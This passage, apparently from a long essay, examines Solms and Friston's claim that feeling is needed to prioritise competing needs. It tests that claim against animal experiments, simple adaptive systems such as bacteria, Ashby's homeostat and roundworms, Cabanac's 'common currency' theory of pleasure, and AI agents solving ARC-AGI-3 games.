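The ranking in their 2018 paper is inherited. They write that vital needs, such as temperature, blood sugar and hydration, "tend to take precedence over all other preferred states". A deviation arouses the animal when it crosses a threshold that depends on the animal's innate preferences. These preferences are also protected from learning. Someone who moves to a noisy street can get rid of the error by coming to expect the noise, but an animal that came to expect a body temperature of 43 °C would die. If evolution sets the weight, rather than the recent history of the error, the larger deficit can have the larger influence, as the last column of the table shows.

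Innate precedence is enough to rank breathing above curiosity, but not to determine whether thirst or cold comes first when both have crossed their thresholds, or when fatigue should overtake hunger. Solms uses these last two cases to show that priorities depend on context. The map of opportunities brings in context, but Solms and Friston give no rule for combining it with the needs, so anyone who builds a simulated agent that shifts precision between needs has to supply one.

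Solms and Friston's inherited thresholds are also quite similar to Simon's alarms. They say that crossing a threshold arouses an unpleasant feeling, which triggers an instinctive and automatic response. Feeling has its distinctive role later, when the instinct fails and the animal has to learn what else would help. On this account, the first selection could be as simple as an alarm going off, and most of the case for feeling depends on what the animal does next.

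### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

Experiments on mice can test parts of this account. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied the dilemma of Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between food and water and cannot choose. They kept 15 mice short of both food and water. In each of 22 sessions, a mouse with its head held still faced two spouts within equal reach, one for water and one for salty liquid food. One odour meant that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick decided which reward it got. Another odour, used on a third of the trials, meant no reward. The mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they were sated.

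The mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then abruptly switched. The fitted chance of a switch was about 6% per choice, giving runs of about 16 choices on average. This behaviour matched none of the three strategies the researchers considered. A mouse might have satisfied one need completely before turning to the other, chosen at random, or always served the larger need, which would soon have led it to alternate regularly between the spouts.

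Mice became steadily more likely to choose water as their thirst increased relative to their hunger. The researchers measured each need by how much more water or food a mouse went on to collect before it stopped. But a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time.

Richman and colleagues used 10-second periods of light to switch on neurons that normally respond to dehydration. Mice that had eaten and drunk their fill sometimes started drinking again, and hungry mice sometimes switched from food to water. At other times the same stimulation had no visible effect. When a mouse did switch, it tended to keep choosing water for at least 10 seconds after the light went off.

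The team recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice. About 20% of the neurons carried information about the next choice during the second before the odour, when the mouse could not know that a choice was coming. These neurons were spread through the hypothalamus, midbrain, striatum and frontal cortex, and the hypothalamus and midbrain held more of the information than the cortex did. The midbrain's importance fits Solms's theory. But because the signal is so widespread, it doesn't show where the choice is made, or whether any single region makes it.

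The researchers model the behaviour as a ball rolling around a landscape with two valleys, one for food and one for water. Hunger and thirst deepen their valleys, and each reward makes the corresponding valley shallower. Random jolts keep the ball moving and occasionally push it into the other valley. With three fitted parameters, the model reproduced the runs of choices and the inconsistent effect of the stimulation. It also correctly predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch after a longer wait.

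The results support Solms's claim that one need at a time governs voluntary behaviour. They fit less well with the idea that the brain ranks its needs again before every action. If the mice had served whichever need was larger each time, those with balanced needs would have gone back and forth between the spouts, because each sip would have made thirst slightly less urgent. Solms could account for the long runs by saying that extra precision keeps the chosen need in control for a while, but his description of how control passes to the next need does not involve chance. Both spouts were equally close, so the experiment did not test whether the brain matches needs to opportunities.

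The model has no variable for feeling, and the data don't show whether it needs one. When a hungry mouse kept eating while the light stimulated its thirst neurons, thirst did not win, so on Solms's view the mouse probably did not feel it. Someone else might think the mouse felt thirsty and hungry at once and happened to keep eating. The licks and recordings would be the same on either view, and also if the mouse felt nothing but its neurons worked as the model describes.

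### Hunger against pain

In *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain*, Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018) studied how the mouse brain settles a conflict between hunger and pain. They found that hunger reduced the animals' responses to inflammatory pain, the kind that persists after an injury, but not to acute pain, the immediate reaction to something harmful. This division makes sense in the wild, where a hungry mouse with a sore paw still has to look for food and pull its paw away from sharp objects.

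The team then traced the effect to a circuit. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus become active when a mouse is hungry, and their activity was enough to suppress the inflammatory pain responses. These neurons connect to many parts of the brain, so the researchers tested the connections separately. The important one runs to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem that also receives pain signals. Activating this connection blocked the response to inflammatory pain as effectively as hunger itself or painkilling drugs. The hunger neurons act there through a chemical messenger called neuropeptide Y.

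Signals of harm can also suppress feeding. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, identified neurons that respond to harmful stimuli and run from the parabrachial nucleus to the lateral hypothalamus. Activating them made mice eat less often and work less hard for food. In the two studies, each need has its own way of suppressing the other.

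Weakening a competing need's signal is similar to what Solms means by adjusting precision, although he emphasizes the extra weight on the winning signal. The location is slightly awkward for his account. He lists the parabrachial nucleus among the structures that monitor the body and pass their errors on to the periaqueductal grey, where he thinks the brain ranks them. If hunger weakens pain in the parabrachial nucleus, some of the prioritizing happens before the signals reach the periaqueductal grey. But Solms says only that the selection occurs "mainly" there, so his account allows some of it to happen elsewhere.

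Alhadeff and colleagues report that hunger reduced the "affective properties" of the pain. Researchers have to infer these properties from a mouse's behaviour, for example from whether it avoids a place where it was in pain before. A hungry mouse that behaves as if its paw hurt less may feel less pain, or it may feel the same pain and respond to it less.

Whether a hungry mouse still feels pain matters for Solms's argument. If hunger stops the pain signal before the mouse feels anything, the brain selects first and the mouse feels only the selected need, so it never weighs one feeling against the other. If the mouse still feels the pain while it looks for food, then an animal can feel a need that its brain has not prioritized, and feeling must involve more than priority. The comparison with painkillers doesn't settle the matter, because some people who take morphine say that the pain has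 gone, and others say that it is still there but no longer bothers them.

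## Whether unfamiliar situations require feeling

The mice already knew what each of the two spouts would give them, and Solms does not claim that an animal needs feeling for that kind of choice. In the 2019 paper, he grants that algorithms could handle predictable situations, then asks how an organism chooses "when the consequences of the choice are unpredictable". He answers that it feels its way, and his claim that feeling is necessary rests on this answer about unpredictable choices.

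In that paper, Solms says only that the physiology suggests this answer. In his recorded conversation with Fields and Levin, he goes further, saying he doesn't see how an organism could manage trial and error without "qualia of some kind". He is reporting only that he can't think of another way, so the obvious check is to look for systems that manage trial and error without qualia.

If an animal had no idea what either of two actions would do, it could not feel which was better before trying one. Its first move would be a guess, and feeling could help only afterwards, by showing whether the guess was good. This step in the argument is therefore about search, in which the animal tries something, registers whether things are getting better or worse, and continues or changes course. Solms adds that thinking can replace some of these tries with "virtual action", which avoids the risk of a fatal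 mistake. But an animal can imagine the result of an action only if it already has some model of the situation.

### The burning building

In Solms and colleagues' evolutionary account of the burning building, a population of animals is trapped inside and begins to behave more randomly. A few happen to escape and pass on any genes that inclined them towards the actions that saved them, so after many fires their descendants might have an instinct for escaping. That instinct would not help the animals that died. They needed a signal while they were still searching, and Solms and colleagues say that air hunger, the feeling of suffocation, supplies it.

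A made-up example shows how useful such a signal is. Suppose the way out has ten junctions, each with one right turn and one wrong turn, which makes 1,024 routes. An animal that found out only at the end whether its route was right would have to try about 512 routes on average. If its air hunger instead grew soon after every wrong turn, and it then went back and took the other way, it would make five wrong turns on average and at most ten. Natural selection would favour an animal with the signal.

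For this search, the animal needs only a detector for one need, a reading that changes fast enough to reflect the latest turn, a built-in setting for which direction of change is good, and a rule such as "go on if it improves, turn back if it gets worse". A small robot with a carbon dioxide meter and the same rule would also make five wrong turns on average. Solms and colleagues compare animals that feel with animals that have no running signal. They do not compare a felt signal with an unfelt one, which would show whether the feeling is necessary.

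People with a rare condition called congenital central hypoventilation syndrome feel little or no shortness of breath when carbon dioxide builds up in their blood. Losing this signal is dangerous, and many patients depend on monitors with alarms to partly replace it. Solms could reply that the monitor only works because the patient, or a parent, is afraid of what it shows. That is a fair point about the patient, but the robot turns back without anyone being afraid.

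The situation in the building is also less unfamiliar than it looks. The layout is new to the animal, but its ancestors evolved to avoid rising carbon dioxide. Feeling does not help when the body cannot detect the danger. Smoke from fires usually contains carbon monoxide, which does not cause air hunger, and people can collapse from it without feeling short of breath. Air hunger can also lead people away from safety. If the corridor to the exit has the thickest smoke, a person who relies on the feeling alone will turn back, while someone who remembers the building's plan can hold their breath and run through.

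### Bacteria that climb gradients

*E. coli*, the gut bacterium from the conversation with Fields and Levin, finds food by a method much like the one in the burning building. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, nearly random direction. Receptors on its surface bind food molecules such as the amino acid serine. When the receptors are binding more than they were a few seconds earlier, the cell tumbles less often, so runs toward food last longer. Runs away from food last about as long as they would if the food were spread evenly.

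The cell gets closer to the food without ever steering towards it, because its runs last longer in that direction. Suppose it swims 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run of each kind takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. At that rate it would cover more than a centimetre in an hour, several thousand times its own length.

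To compare the present with the recent past, the bacterium needs a memory, which it has in its receptors. The cell modifies them chemically as the concentration changes. These modifications lag a few seconds behind the concentration and gradually cancel its effect, so the cell responds to change rather than to the amount of food. In an evenly rich broth, it soon resumes its usual rate of tumbling. On Solms's account, valence follows the direction of change in much the same way.

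The bacterium has a continuous signal of whether conditions are getting better or worse, and this signal guides its trial and error in places new to it and its ancestors. If that were enough to require feeling, bacteria would have to feel. Solms wrote in 2019 that he did not claim that all living creatures are conscious, and that thermostats and the reflexes that control blood pressure are not conscious.

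Solms would most likely reply that the bacterium's behaviour is stereotyped. In the conversation, he contrasts a "monotonous reflex" with an organism that says to itself, in effect, "Let me try this, let me try that." Every *E. coli* cell has the same two movements and the same rule for switching between them, and a cell that finds food learns nothing it could use the next day. On this view, the tumbling only looks like trial and error, because evolution fixed the procedure and nothing that happens to the cell can revise it.

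Solms could also accept that bacteria feel something. He tells Fields and Levin that he is learning from them that consciousness emerged "a lot earlier than I ever thought", and he speaks of conscious proto-feelings in very simple organisms. The bacterium would then not be a counterexample, but the contrast with reflexes would no longer support the step from novelty to feeling, because the line between a reflex and a felt search would fall somewhere inside a single cell.

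### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine that is harder to call stereotyped. His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The position of each magnet controlled an electric current to the other units, so moving one disturbed all of them. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets would either settle back to the centre or push one another further out.

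Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, each of which gave the unit's connections a different setting that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch moved to the next position only when the unit's magnet went past a limit. If the magnet stayed out, the switch moved again, and the changes stopped when all four magnets were back within their limits. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If one combination in ten were stable, the machine would need about ten tries on average to find one.

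When Ashby reversed a connection in the homeostat, so that a push that had corrected a deviation now made it worse, the machine searched until it found a setting that worked. It also adapted when he joined two of its magnets so that they could only move together. The machine had no stored list of solutions to these disturbances. Solms's concession about predictable situations seems to assume an algorithm that relies on such a list and would therefore fail in an unexpected situation. The homeostat can adapt without a forecast of what will go wrong because it searches for a solution.

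The homeostat lacks some of the abilities needed in the burning building. Its switches respond only when a magnet goes out of bounds, not when things get slightly better or worse, so the machine is more like the animal that has to try whole routes. This makes its search very slow when there are many variables and few good settings. It also keeps no record of settings that worked before, so if a disturbance goes away and later returns, the machine has to search again.

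Solms would probably class the homeostat with the refrigerator, since he says that the advantage of feeling over simpler homeostasis is the capacity for intentional behaviour in unpredicted situations. But a refrigerator always makes the same correction, while the homeostat changes its corrections according to a fixed rule. Solms cannot object to a fixed rule as such, because he and his colleagues hold that an artificial agent like theirs may feel, even though they say it is deterministic and its program runs the same way every time. They put more weight on whether an agent's choices depend on its own past experience as well as on its programming. This would exclude both the homeostat and the bacterium, because they accumulate hardly any experience.

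### Learning inside the body

A better test is therefore a system that solves new problems and retains the solutions, such as the human immune system. When an unfamiliar virus arrives, certain white blood cells multiply and mutate their antibody genes at random. The better a cell's antibodies bind the virus, the more help the cell gets to survive and multiply, and most of the others die. After several rounds, the antibodies are much better, and some of the successful cells remain for years. People feel ill during this process, but they don't feel which antibodies bind the virus best.

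Solms lists the immune system beside the digestive and respiratory systems as having a homeostatic task of its own, so it falls within the scope of his theory. He could answer that the immune system doesn't need feeling because it doesn't face the action bottleneck. Millions of cells can try different antibodies at once, whereas a person in a burning building can only go one way at a time. In 2019 he claimed that feeling lets an organism regulate its needs "through thinking and voluntary action", which the immune system does not do. This answer is reasonable, but it means that a new situation requires feeling only if the organism must also choose one action at a time. The homeostat also shows that a machine can search one setting after another.

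The biologist Michael Levin gives Solms a stranger example. When his laboratory put flatworms in a solution of barium, which blocks channels that their nerve cells depend on, the worms' heads burst overnight. Over the next couple of weeks they grew new heads that barium did not harm. Flatworms never meet barium in the wild, yet only a couple of dozen genes were working differently in the new heads. Levin points out that the worms have no time to try random combinations of some 20,000 genes, and that many of the wrong changes would kill them. He does not know whether their cells search in a directed way or recognize a similarity to a problem they have met before.

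The worms' bodies clearly solve an unfamiliar problem without voluntary behaviour, and for part of the time without a head. But Levin thinks it plausible that there is something it is like to be part of such a process. Nobody knows how the worms do it, so they support Solms's critics less than the homeostat does, whose every step is visible.

### Learning from cues that people cannot see

Human experience gives the novelty step some support. Solms writes that conscious thought becomes unconscious as soon as it can, and that feeling lasts only as long as the task remains unresolved. Learner drivers, for example, have to attend to every gear change, but a few years later they change gear while talking about something else. Solms applies the same idea to emotions. An animal inherits the tendency to freeze or flee but must learn what to fear and what else it could do, and he thinks it feels fear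 because the instinct leaves these things open. Awareness and unfamiliarity do tend to go together in people, but this does not show that people need feeling in order to learn.

In 2008, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tested whether people can learn from rewards without being aware of the cues that predict them. On each trial, they flashed a symbol between other images, too briefly for people to see it. Participants then chose whether to gamble or play safe. One symbol meant that the gamble would win money, another that it would lose money, and a third that nothing would happen. People gradually came to gamble more often after the winning symbol than after the losing one, even though a separate test indicated that they could not tell the symbols apart. Activity in the striatum, a deep brain region important for learning from reward, varied with the symbols' values.

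In 2021, Skora and colleagues ran experiments similar to those that had reported learning from unseen cues, but checked more carefully whether people were really unaware of the cues. They found learning when people were aware of the cue and no good evidence of it when they were not, and concluded that this sort of learning requires awareness in humans. The disagreement is partly about measurement. The effect of hidden cues is small, so a few glimpses of the symbols could produce it, and an insensitive test of awareness would not detect those glimpses. But hidden cues are also weak, so the later experiments could have missed a small effect. Still, their results are good reason not to treat learning from unseen cues as established.

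Neither result settles much about Solms's argument, because both studies hid the cue but not the reward. The participants could see whether they had won or lost, and were presumably pleased or annoyed. Solms holds that perception can be unconscious while feeling cannot, so he could accept the 2008 result and say that participants learned from the pleasure of winning. He could also accept the 2021 result, since he thinks people learn by attaching a feeling to something they perceive, which he sums up as "feeling *about that*".

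To test the novelty step, researchers would have to keep participants from feeling an action's benefit and see whether they still got better at choosing it. Even then, the researchers would have to rely on participants' reports that they had felt nothing.

### AI agents in games without instructions

Artificial agents have recently become very good at one kind of unfamiliar situation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, released in March 2026 to test how AI systems cope with environments they have not seen before. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and the actions it may take at each step. The agent is not told the rules or the goal, and it gets no score that rises as it comes closer to winning. It has to work out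 what the coloured shapes are, what its actions do to them and what counts as success.

The scoring compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on the foundation's restricted set of games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the most recent ARC-AGI-3 score among the leading models as 100%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026.

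These scores depend on both the model and its "harness", the software that runs the model and manages what it remembers between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model scored 62.7% in September when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

The agents succeed by a different method from someone feeling their way out of a building. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules, invented its own shorthand for tracking them, and used them to plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes this method explicit. A model writes the game's rules as a computer program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far,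 and uses it to plan. When the game does something unpredicted, the model revises the program. Zeng and colleagues report a score of about 99% on the public games, which ARC Prize has not verified.

A person who smells smoke gets a signal after every turn, but the games give no such signal. Following a gradient would not help an agent in them until it had decided what to aim for. The agents instead use prediction errors about the game, which Solms could fairly call a way of reducing uncertainty. But these errors are about how the game works, and they are pleasant or unpleasant only if the models feel, which is a separate question. If the models don't feel, coping with an unfamiliar environment does not by itself require feeling.

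The agents test only part of step 5, because they pursue one set goal, finishing the levels in few moves. They have to discover what winning means in each game, but they never have to weigh winning against anything else. Nothing runs out while they think, and a wrong move only makes them less efficient. Solms and colleagues say that large language models lack existential stakes, since a wrong answer does not affect the model's survival, whereas their own agent comes closer to its end when it misjudges its needs. Stakes would explain why an outcome mattered to an agent, but they would not help it work out how to win. Competing needs, by contrast, make the task itself harder. A closer test would be a game in which the agent's fuel and warmth were both running down, and it had to discover how to restore each and which to restore first.

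## The opposite argument, that feeling is a common currency

Solms's case for feeling starts from the claim that needs cannot be added up. The physiologist Michel Cabanac started from nearly the opposite claim and reached a similar conclusion. In *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), he argued that to choose, an animal must value all its options on a single scale, or common currency, whichever need they serve, and that this scale is pleasure.

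Cabanac's first premise is much like Solms's action bottleneck. The ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly had argued in 1975 that such a bottleneck requires the brain to compare the merits of different actions at some point where all the motives converge. Cabanac complained that such theories never explained how the animal decides. He proposed that it does whatever gives it the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure.

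Pleasure suits this job because it varies with the state of the body. Moderate heat on the skin is pleasant to a chilled person and unpleasant to an overheated one, and it becomes roughly neutral once the person's temperature returns to normal. Solms and Friston later described valence similarly, as something that stops when the deficit is gone. An animal with feelings like these can regulate its temperature and blood sugar without knowing anything about either.

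Cabanac also thinks pleasure spares the brain from storing a separate response for every situation. He compares it to the multiplication function on a calculator, which is much simpler than a list of every possible product. Solms also worries about this combinatorial explosion, but he concludes that the brain keeps its needs in separate compartments, while Cabanac thinks it uses a single number for all of them.

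Suppose eating lettuce would give a lizard 5 units of pleasure, and the cold air around the lettuce would give it 3 units of displeasure. The total is 2, so the lizard goes to the lettuce. If the cold would give it 6 units of displeasure, the total is −1 and the lizard stays. This is a plain sum, and when the woman in the burning building chose by a plain sum of deficits, she went to the smoky cellar. But Cabanac adds up displeasures, and displeasure could grow faster than the deficit that causes it. If it grew with the square of the deficit, she would go to the landing instead.

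Solms's examples of "total need" are therefore no objection to Cabanac's theory, but they do point to a gap in it. The theory depends on how the body converts a shortage of air or a fall in temperature into an amount of displeasure. Cabanac measured these amounts but did not explain how the body sets them.

### Twelve people and a cold room

In Cabanac's best-known experiment, 12 volunteers each took part in three sessions. In one, they played a video game for an hour and rated how pleasant it was every five minutes. In another, the room cooled from 25 to 7 °C over an hour while they rated the temperature, using positive numbers for pleasure and negative for displeasure. In the third, they played the game while the room cooled, and could leave whenever they wanted.

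For each volunteer, Cabanac calculated when the displeasure of the cold would cancel the pleasure of the game. The volunteers typically left about five minutes after that moment. The predicted times ranged from about 5 minutes to more than an hour, and their correlation with the actual times was 0.98. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when people would leave.

Nobody had told the volunteers how many points of cold should equal a point of fun. The prediction would probably have failed if they had rated the two in different units, so the result suggests that people can rate very different motives on one scale. However, the cold ratings alone might have predicted much of the result, because people who hate the cold will leave early whatever they are playing.

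Two of Cabanac's other experiments are better evidence that people weigh both sides. Volunteers earned money for as long as they endured a cold room or the pain of tensing their thighs. The time they lasted rose with the logarithm of the pay, so each doubling of the pay added roughly the same amount of time.

It is harder to show that the pleasure makes the decision. An unfelt process could value the cold and the game, then produce both the ratings and the decision to leave, and the two would match just as well. Cabanac describes adding up pleasures as "hardly conscious". So on his account, people feel the cold and enjoy the game but are barely aware of comparing them, which suggests that feeling supplies the inputs to the comparison and something else carries it out.

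Cabanac drew a very broad conclusion from these results, saying in Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) that pleasure lets people make "any, and I mean any, decision in our lives". But his experiments set only two motives against each other at a time, and he conceded in 1992 that situations with more than two are very difficult to handle and understand. Solms's argument is about animals with several needs, such as the deer at the stream, which has three.

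A referee objected that people go on diets, read unpleasant books and give things up for their relatives. Cabanac replied that these are conflicts of motives like the others, and on his theory the larger pleasure wins. This reply can explain any choice, unless somebody measures the pleasures before the person chooses, as Cabanac did with the video game.

### Valence as the common denominator

Solms wrote in the précis that needs have no common denominator. If that is true of every kind of scale, Cabanac's currency cannot exist. But in his recorded conversation with Fields and Levin, Solms comes much closer to Cabanac's position. He repeats that needs cannot be reduced to a common denominator, but soon afterwards says "that common denominator is the valence". An increase in free energy is bad for any organism and a decrease is good, whichever need is responsible.

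The two statements are consistent if the first is about bodily units and the second is about what is good or bad for the animal. Solms also doubts that anything has to measure the organism's total free energy. If each compartment reduces its own, the total falls whether or not anything measures it, just as a school becomes quieter when every class does.

This works as long as the compartments don't interfere with one another. When two needs require different actions, something has to compare them. Solms suggests that the midbrain only has to rank them, which commits him to a weak shared scale, one that has an order but not necessarily units.

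In *Sensory pleasure* (1979), Cabanac described sensation as having a quality, an intensity and an affective part, which is the pleasure or displeasure. He and Solms both hold that a feeling has a particular quality as well as being good or bad. Cabanac thinks an animal chooses only by how good or bad its feelings are, but Solms thinks it needs their qualities to keep track of which need it is serving.

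Cabanac and Solms still disagree about whether motives combine or compete. Cabanac adds up every pleasure and displeasure, however small, whereas Solms argues that one need takes priority over the others.

In another of Cabanac's experiments, people in swimsuits walked on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour, in temperatures from 5 to 25 °C and on slopes from level to 24%. They rated the temperature and the effort separately. In later sessions, Cabanac fixed either the temperature or the slope and let them choose the other. At 10 °C, one person chose a slope of 23.5%, and on a level treadmill the same person chose 26 °C. These choices fell in the range where the two ratings added up to a positive number.

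The walkers found a compromise between fatigue and cold, much as the deer could by going to the sheltered spring. This fits Cabanac's sum better than the idea that one need takes over at a time. The walkers also rated both discomforts while exposed to both, which seems to contradict Solms's view that people feel only the need that has priority. But Solms and colleagues allow an exception when attention is "purposefully directed", and asking for a rating directs attention. The video game experiment can't settle the question, because the ratings came from the other two sessions. The players may have felt cold all along, or only shortly before they left.

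### Feeling in the Cambrian

In his 2023 book *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*, the philosopher Walter Veit uses the idea of a common currency to explain how consciousness evolved. In the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, animals evolved bodies that could move in many ways, which gave them far more possible actions than their ancestors had. Veit thinks some earlier organisms could move a little but lost the ability because they could not cope with the choices it gave them. In his view, the Cambrian animals coped by ranking their options on one scale, and this scale is feeling.

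Veit suggests that the first feelings were simply good or bad, "without any felt sensory richness". In his account, the first conscious animals could feel that something was wrong without feeling hungry or cold, which puts him further from Solms than Cabanac is.

Jeremy Pober points out in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, a reply to Veit, that such an animal has no idea why it feels bad. If it felt bad yesterday and eating helped, it has to retain that information, or it "might just flop around" when it feels bad today. Solms could say that a distinct feeling of hunger would help, but the animal would still need a memory of what worked, because hunger alone doesn't tell it what to eat.

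Pober's main objection is that Veit argues for a common scale when he needs to argue for a felt one. Pober grants that animals able to move would have needed to rank their options, but he describes two ways they could have done so without feeling anything.

Unconscious affect influences behaviour as pleasure does, but nobody feels it. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured more after happy faces, and less after angry ones, than a comparison group did, but reported no change in how they felt. In a second experiment, people took one sip, and those who had seen happy faces rated the drink as tastier and more valuable. Pober adds that hidden faces also affect the amygdala, a brain region important for emotion, and the electrical conductance of the skin. He therefore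 thinks the faces changed people's affect, not just their beliefs.

The second experiment could also support Cabanac, because people who say a drink tastes better are normally reporting more pleasure. The faces may have changed how the drink felt without changing people's general mood, or changed their mood too slightly for a questionnaire to detect. Either way, people didn't know what had influenced them, but they might still have chosen by what they felt.

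Pober's other candidate is reward learning. An animal's reward system stores an expected value for each kind of thing and corrects it after each experience. For example, if an animal expects 4 units of reward from a bush, gets 8, and corrects a quarter of the error, it will expect 5 on its next visit. All rewards are on one scale, so the system can compare its stored value for berries with its value for warmth. Pober argues that this can happen without awareness. In one experiment, people worked for sums of money shown too briefly for them to notice, and larger sums increased both their arousal and the activity in brain areas related to motivation.

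A feeling exists only while an animal is having it, so it cannot store anything. Pober infers that a system for storing values probably evolved before feeling did, because an animal that kept no record of its evaluations would gain little from them. Pober also expects unfelt affect to come before felt affect, because felt affect is more complex and so needs more resources.

Neither inference gives a date. Pober places the reward system at least as far back as the common ancestor of all mammals, which lived hundreds of millions of years after the Cambrian began. He needs a general argument about usefulness to place it earlier. The argument about resources also assumes that feeling is something extra, added to the process that evaluates. Solms denies this, saying that the right kind of prioritizing is feeling. If he is right, evolution could not have selected a version that saved resources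 by leaving feeling out.

But Pober's objection doesn't depend on his evolutionary story. If an unfelt scale could have compared competing needs, the fact that animals require a scale is no reason to expect feeling. Pober suggests that Veit could repair his argument by explaining what an animal gains when its common currency is conscious.

### Cold rats, cold lizards and shocked crabs

Cabanac thought that animals, like people, choose by pleasure. In 1983, he and K. G. Johnson trained rats to eat during the same two hours each day, and once a week put very palatable food 16 metres from their warm shelter, in turbulent air at −15 °C. The rats had unlimited ordinary food in the shelter but still ran out repeatedly for short meals in the cold. They took up to half of the day's nutrients there, and some got frostbite on their ears and tails. When the distant food was less palatable, they went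 only once or twice and stayed less time.

The rats did not need the distant food, so they seem to have put up with the cold for the taste. Cabanac interprets this as pleasure outweighing displeasure, but he had no ratings from the rats and inferred their pleasure from their behavior. In his experiments with people, he had measured pleasure and used it to predict behavior.

Balasko and Cabanac (1998) reported a similar experiment in *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict between temperature regulation and palatable food*. Young iguanas could leave a warm refuge, which contained their standard food, to eat lettuce in the cold. The time since they had last eaten lettuce, from one to eight days, did not affect how long they stayed at it, so they were not making up for a shortage. When the area around the lettuce was colder, they went there less often and spent less time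 eating.

The lizards made fewer visits to the lettuce when the air was colder, which suggests that the cold affected their decisions to set out. A lizard that simply ran home when its body had cooled to a certain point would also spend less time in colder air, but it would not make fewer trips, because it would warm up just as quickly in the refuge. Balasko and Cabanac say that the findings support a common currency, but lizards that had learned to avoid the lettuce on very cold days could have behaved the same way.

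Cabanac thought emotion evolved somewhere between amphibians and reptiles. Handling raises a lizard's heart rate but doesn't significantly raise a frog's, and mammals and reptiles develop a fever under stress while frogs and fish do not. He took the iguanas' choices as confirmation that reptiles feel pleasure. But if animals without any of these signs of emotion also make trade-offs, the iguanas' choices are weak evidence of where in evolution feeling began.

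The hermit crab *Pagurus bernhardus* lives in empty snail shells and prefers some species of shell to others. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave some crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only the shocked crabs left, and fewer of them left shells of a preferred species. In another of their experiments, crabs left the less popular kind of shell at a lower voltage. Magee and Elwood (2016), in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, gradually raised the voltage while the water carried the odour of a predator, a harmless animal or nothing. They found that the crabs also traded off avoiding the shock against avoiding the predator.

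Most of Elwood and Appel's crabs stayed in their shells despite the shock. When the researchers offered a new shell after the shocks had ended, shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to move into it. They also approached it faster, examined it for less time and probed its opening less with their claws.

Elwood and Appel infer that the crabs were not acting by reflex, because a reflex would have made them leave any shell in the same way. They say only that the results are consistent with the idea of pain. They suggest inferring pain when an animal not only trades a harmful stimulus off against its other motives but also remembers the experience and avoids the situation in future.

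### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, also makes trade-offs. In *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans* (2016), Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues put worms behind a barrier of solution so concentrated that crossing it threatened to dry them out, with the smell of food on the other side. Hungry worms were more likely to cross.

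The researchers traced this decision to a single neuron. *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a review, identifies it as RIM, which signals with a chemical called tyramine. When a worm is well fed, tyramine levels are high, which makes the sensory neurons that detect the barrier respond more strongly, so the worm tends to turn back. Hunger weakens the signal, so the barrier has less effect. The mechanism was broadly similar in the hungry mice that responded less to a sore paw.

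More than one kind of circuit in the worm can do this weighing. *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans* describes experiments on AVA, a neuron that helps drive the worm backwards. When the researchers puffed a repellent at a worm's nose for two seconds, AVA's voltage rose and stayed high for some time. The rise was much smaller when the worm was also in a solution that smelled of food. The smell had no such effect in worms whose AVA neurons could not properly receive the inhibitory signal.

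The repellent raises the voltage of the neuron AVA and the smell of food lowers it, so the worm has a common scale for the two. This is a small example of the convergence that McFarland and Sibly thought necessary. If a common currency were enough to show feeling, this neuron would be reason to conclude that worms feel.

Someone could accept that conclusion, as Solms might, since having only 302 neurons doesn't prove that a worm feels nothing. But the experiments give doubters no reason to change their minds, because the circuit can explain the choice without assuming that the worm feels anything.

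The worm may also make trade-offs weaker evidence that crabs feel pain. Suppose someone is 50% confident that crabs feel pain and thinks that every animal that feels pain makes trade-offs. If only 20% of animals that don't feel pain also made them, finding a trade-off in crabs would raise that person's confidence to 83%. If 90% did, it would rise only to 53%. The simplicity of the worm's circuit is a reason to think that the true share is high.

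Elwood and Appel's requirement of memory strengthens the evidence, but less than it seems to. Yun Zhang and colleagues showed in 2005 that *C. elegans* learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have infected it. Infection can also cancel the effect of hunger on how worms respond to danger, according to *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*. A worm can therefore combine at least three considerations: hunger, danger, and illness.

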